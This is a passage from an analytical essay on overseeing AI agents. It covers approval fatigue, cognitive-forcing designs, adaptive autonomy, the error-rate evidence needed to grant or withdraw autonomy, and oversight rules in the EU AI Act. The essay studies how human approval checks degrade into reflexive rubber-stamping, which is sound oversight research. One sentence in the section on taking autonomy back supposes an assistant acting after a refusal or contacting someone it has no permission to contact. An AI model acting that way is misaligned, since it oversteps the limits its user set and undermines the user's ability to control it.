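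In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it changed their task list in Notion, a note-taking program, even though they always said yes. They proposed granting permission for selected pages or for half an hour at a time, either of which is much narrower than allowing everything.

Other early reactions were warmer. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, was sceptical about proactive agents until she set up a dot and began getting notifications that "honestly amazed" her. She doesn't say how many were useless. Missed messages are harder for an early user to report, because an assistant that sends notifications only when something matters doesn't show what it has left out. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, notes that Duet might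 misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent. If it leaves a client's request out of the morning brief, a user who has stopped reading the inbox won't find out until the client complains. A link at the end of the brief to the 34 messages it left out would give the user a chance to find the request sooner. A few accounts from the first weeks can't show how often any of this happens.

### Why people approve without reading

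Suppose an assistant asks for permission 40 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. Reading each request properly takes 15 seconds, so the user spends about two hours reading for every harmful request they find. Reading the other 499 never changes their answer. Approving a request also lets work they want done continue, a small reward they hardly ever get for refusing.

*Claude Code Auto Mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they weren't reading the requests, since most were presumably harmless. Research on older kinds of prompt gives better evidence of inattention. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to show that activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply by the second time people saw a security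 warning, though less if the warning's appearance kept changing. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of the phone users studied paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation.

People who tire of approving actions may also grant too much permission at once. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of the company's own users had given a coding agent standing permission to run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

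ChatGPT's approval card sometimes includes an "Always allow" button. This is convenient, but it presents users with the biggest decision while they are busy with something else. A weekly review would be a better time for that decision.

The most useful change is probably to ask for approval less often, for instance only when a request is ambiguous. Wording can also help. Users can answer "Send this invitation?" by reflex, but to answer "Wednesday the 9th or Wednesday the 16th?" they have to think about the detail most likely to be wrong.

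### Making people think before they accept advice

Psychologists call a design that interrupts a quick, habitual answer *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace to make a meal healthier. Some made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked. People with these designs followed the AI less often when it was wrong than people who got a suggestion and an explanation immediately.

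Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose among them by user satisfaction would reject the most effective ones. People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more than others, though the others may need the protection more.

Later researchers have looked for gentler methods. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) reported that overreliance fell when the AI gave only part of its explanation and left people to work out the rest. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why its own choice differed. Among the 628 participants, those who got these explanations later made better decisions on their own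 than those who got ordinary ones, and they were no less accurate while using the AI. A mail assistant could do this by writing, "You usually meet Ana on Thursdays, but she's away until Friday".

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may not always matter, since the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial improved whether they saw it before or after making their own judgment. But they had years of training in forming their own view of a case, while someone using a mail assistant may have no view until they see its suggestion.

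None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people get used to the extra step. A ten-second wait before each of twenty invitations adds only about three minutes a week, but users could easily spend those ten seconds looking at something else. Forcing is easier to justify for the few invitations that could do serious damage.

### Letting autonomy change over time

An assistant's level of autonomy can change over time. In *adaptable* automation the user changes it, as with ChatGPT's permission settings. In *adaptive* automation the system changes it, for instance when the user seems overloaded.

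The best argument for letting a system decide when to hand work back to people comes from a flight simulation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), the automation handed its monitoring task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of the session. After it took over again, they noticed more of its failures than people who had never had the task back. A user who is bored with watching is unlikely to ask for the task, so a mail assistant could leave a few requests a month for the user to arrange.

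Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) compared letting people set the level of automation with letting the system change it, in *A Comparison of Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Under Different Levels of Environmental Stress*. Thirty-six people ran a simulated industrial process for four hours. Performance was about the same either way. But people who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. With twelve people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in performance.

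In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code, a coding agent that users can set to ask before each action or to run with every action approved in advance.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved in advance | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

People who approve everything in advance also interrupt more. Anthropic's explanation is that they now watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step, and step in when something looks wrong. This is close to supervisory control and is probably a better use of an expert's attention than answering 40 permission requests.

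There are other explanations. When an agent doesn't stop for permission, a turn contains more steps, so there is more to interrupt. Experienced users may also give it harder work, and people who disliked the tool never became experienced users. An interruption doesn't show that the user caught a mistake. Even experienced users interrupted fewer than one turn in ten.

Claude did some of the supervising too, by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic also found that the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that users' habits had changed as well as Claude's ability.

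### How much evidence a promotion needs

Suppose the mail assistant has sent 300 invitations with the user's approval, all of them correct, and the user is thinking of letting it send them alone. If its true error rate is $e$ and mistakes are independent, the chance of $n$ invitations in a row without an error is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this at 5% gives the highest error rate that such a record leaves open with 95% confidence:

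$$e=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Handling 300 invitations without a mistake suggests that an assistant's error rate is at most about 1%. The real rate may be far lower, but an assistant that gets one invitation in a hundred wrong would have about a 5% chance of handling all 300 correctly. If the assistant makes one mistake, supporting the same 1% limit takes over 50% more invitations.

| To show that the error rate is below | With no mistakes | With one mistake | Time at 20 a week, no mistakes |
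|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 3 weeks |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 | 15 weeks |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | almost 3 years |

Which row matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. By the earlier calculation, ordinary invitations are worth checking only if more than about 2.1% are wrong. A run of 143 correct invitations is enough to rule that out, which takes about seven weeks. For the important client, the limit was about 0.4%, and ruling out a higher error rate takes about 720 correct invitations in a row, or nearly seven years at two a week. In practice the user will never collect that much evidence, so invitations to this client should keep needing approval however good the assistant seems.

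A good assistant can also fail the test. One with an error rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 invitations, so a user who insists on a perfect record will often deny more autonomy to a tool that is reliable enough for it.

The calculation also assumes that the user notices every mistake. If they read every invitation and catch 80% of the errors, finding none in 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. If they read one in four, the limit rises to about 5%. Approvals given without reading the invitation are no evidence of accuracy, and a system that gains autonomy after a long run of approvals may do so only because its user got tired of checking. It would be better to count only the invitations that someone has checked afterwards, for example by asking whether the right people came at the right time.

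The 300 invitations also have to resemble the ones that will follow. If they all named a clear date, they provide almost no evidence about how the tool handles "maybe Wednesday afternoon", and at five ambiguous requests a week, collecting 300 of those takes more than a year. A developer with a thousand users can collect 300 cases in an afternoon, but the resulting error rate is an average, and the rate may be much higher for someone who works across four time zones. The developer's data can justify a starting level of autonomy for everyone, but raising that level for a particular user requires evidence from that user's own mail.

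### When to take autonomy back

Taking autonomy away should require less evidence than granting it, because taking it away by mistake does little harm. If the assistant goes back to asking for approval on 20 invitations a week, the user loses about 20 minutes a week.

Suppose the user promoted the assistant because they believed its error rate was at most 1%, and will demote it if two invitations turn out wrong in the same week. At an error rate of exactly 1%, this would happen by chance in about one week in 60. If an update has raised the rate to 5%, it would happen in about one week in four. With this rule, the user would therefore detect a serious decline after about a month on average, if mistakes come to light. Colleagues usually complain about a wrong invitation, but nobody complains about one the assistant should have sent and didn't, so the user still needs to check a sample.

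Some events should reduce the assistant's autonomy regardless of its past record. If the assistant acts after a refusal or writes to someone it has no permission to contact, it has broken a rule, and the user should withdraw the permission until the developer can explain what happened. When the model changes, a new app is connected or the user starts a new job, the old record may no longer apply. It may also no longer apply if the user hasn't opened the log for a month, because nobody has been supervising the assistant. Permissions that expire after a few months would handle many of these cases without anyone having to remember to review them.

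After a mistake, the user should reduce the assistant's autonomy only for the action that went wrong. An assistant that confuses one Wednesday with another can still file newsletters. The control has to be easy to find so that the user can act quickly. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot's user can pause it at any time, but a pause also stops the work the dot does well, so users may put it off longer than they would a narrower change. Users may also need to disconnect an app, because changing its permission in ChatGPT doesn't revoke the access they have already given it.

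### Whether any agent should be fully autonomous

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that no agent should be able to write and run its own code beyond any constraints that people have set, because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Such an agent inherits the language model's mistakes and can carry them into other systems before anyone sees them. People who trust the agent too much are also less likely to look. The researchers are most concerned about safety, because a safety failure can kill people and damage everything else that people value.

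Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents with partial autonomy, which can bring many of the benefits while a person keeps control.

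The case is persuasive for actions that serious. But showing that risk rises with autonomy doesn't settle how much autonomy to grant, because the benefits may rise too, and a wrong calendar entry harms hardly anyone. The argument also depends on the person being able to catch mistakes. The officers in 1980 had independent systems to compare, plenty of reason to doubt the warning, and nothing more important to do. Someone approving their fortieth request of the day has none of these advantages, so keeping them in the process may add very little safety.

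Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a more capable agent need not be more autonomous. They propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates* to developers. A certificate would show other developers, and other agents, how much an agent does without its user. A company could then refuse to connect its booking system to an agent that acts without approval. Feng and colleagues also think that leaving the user only to observe is usually a bad idea, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether to rule out full autonomy or regulate it.

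One practical difficulty with certification would be that a product can span several levels. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public index of agents, places OpenAI's 2025 agent at levels two, three and four, because the user can take over, the agent can ask for feedback, and it sometimes goes ahead if the user doesn't answer. Another difficulty is that the "user" in Feng and colleagues' definition can be another AI system. An agent that needs approval for every action might therefore never show anything to a person, so a certificate would have to state who approves the actions.

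More seriously, a certificate describes a tool's design, not how people use it. If a user approves every request unread, an agent certified to act only with approval is in practice acting alone. An inspector could test for this by planting a few wrong requests among the real ones, with the users' consent, and counting how many they approve.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Those overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it, and to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

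The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only arranges meetings is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applications in a recruiter's inbox probably would.

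Awareness is a modest requirement. Skitka's training on automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error, and her pairs did no better than people working alone, which casts doubt on the two-person rule. To meet the article's purpose as well as its wording, a provider would have to measure how many wrong outputs its users catch.
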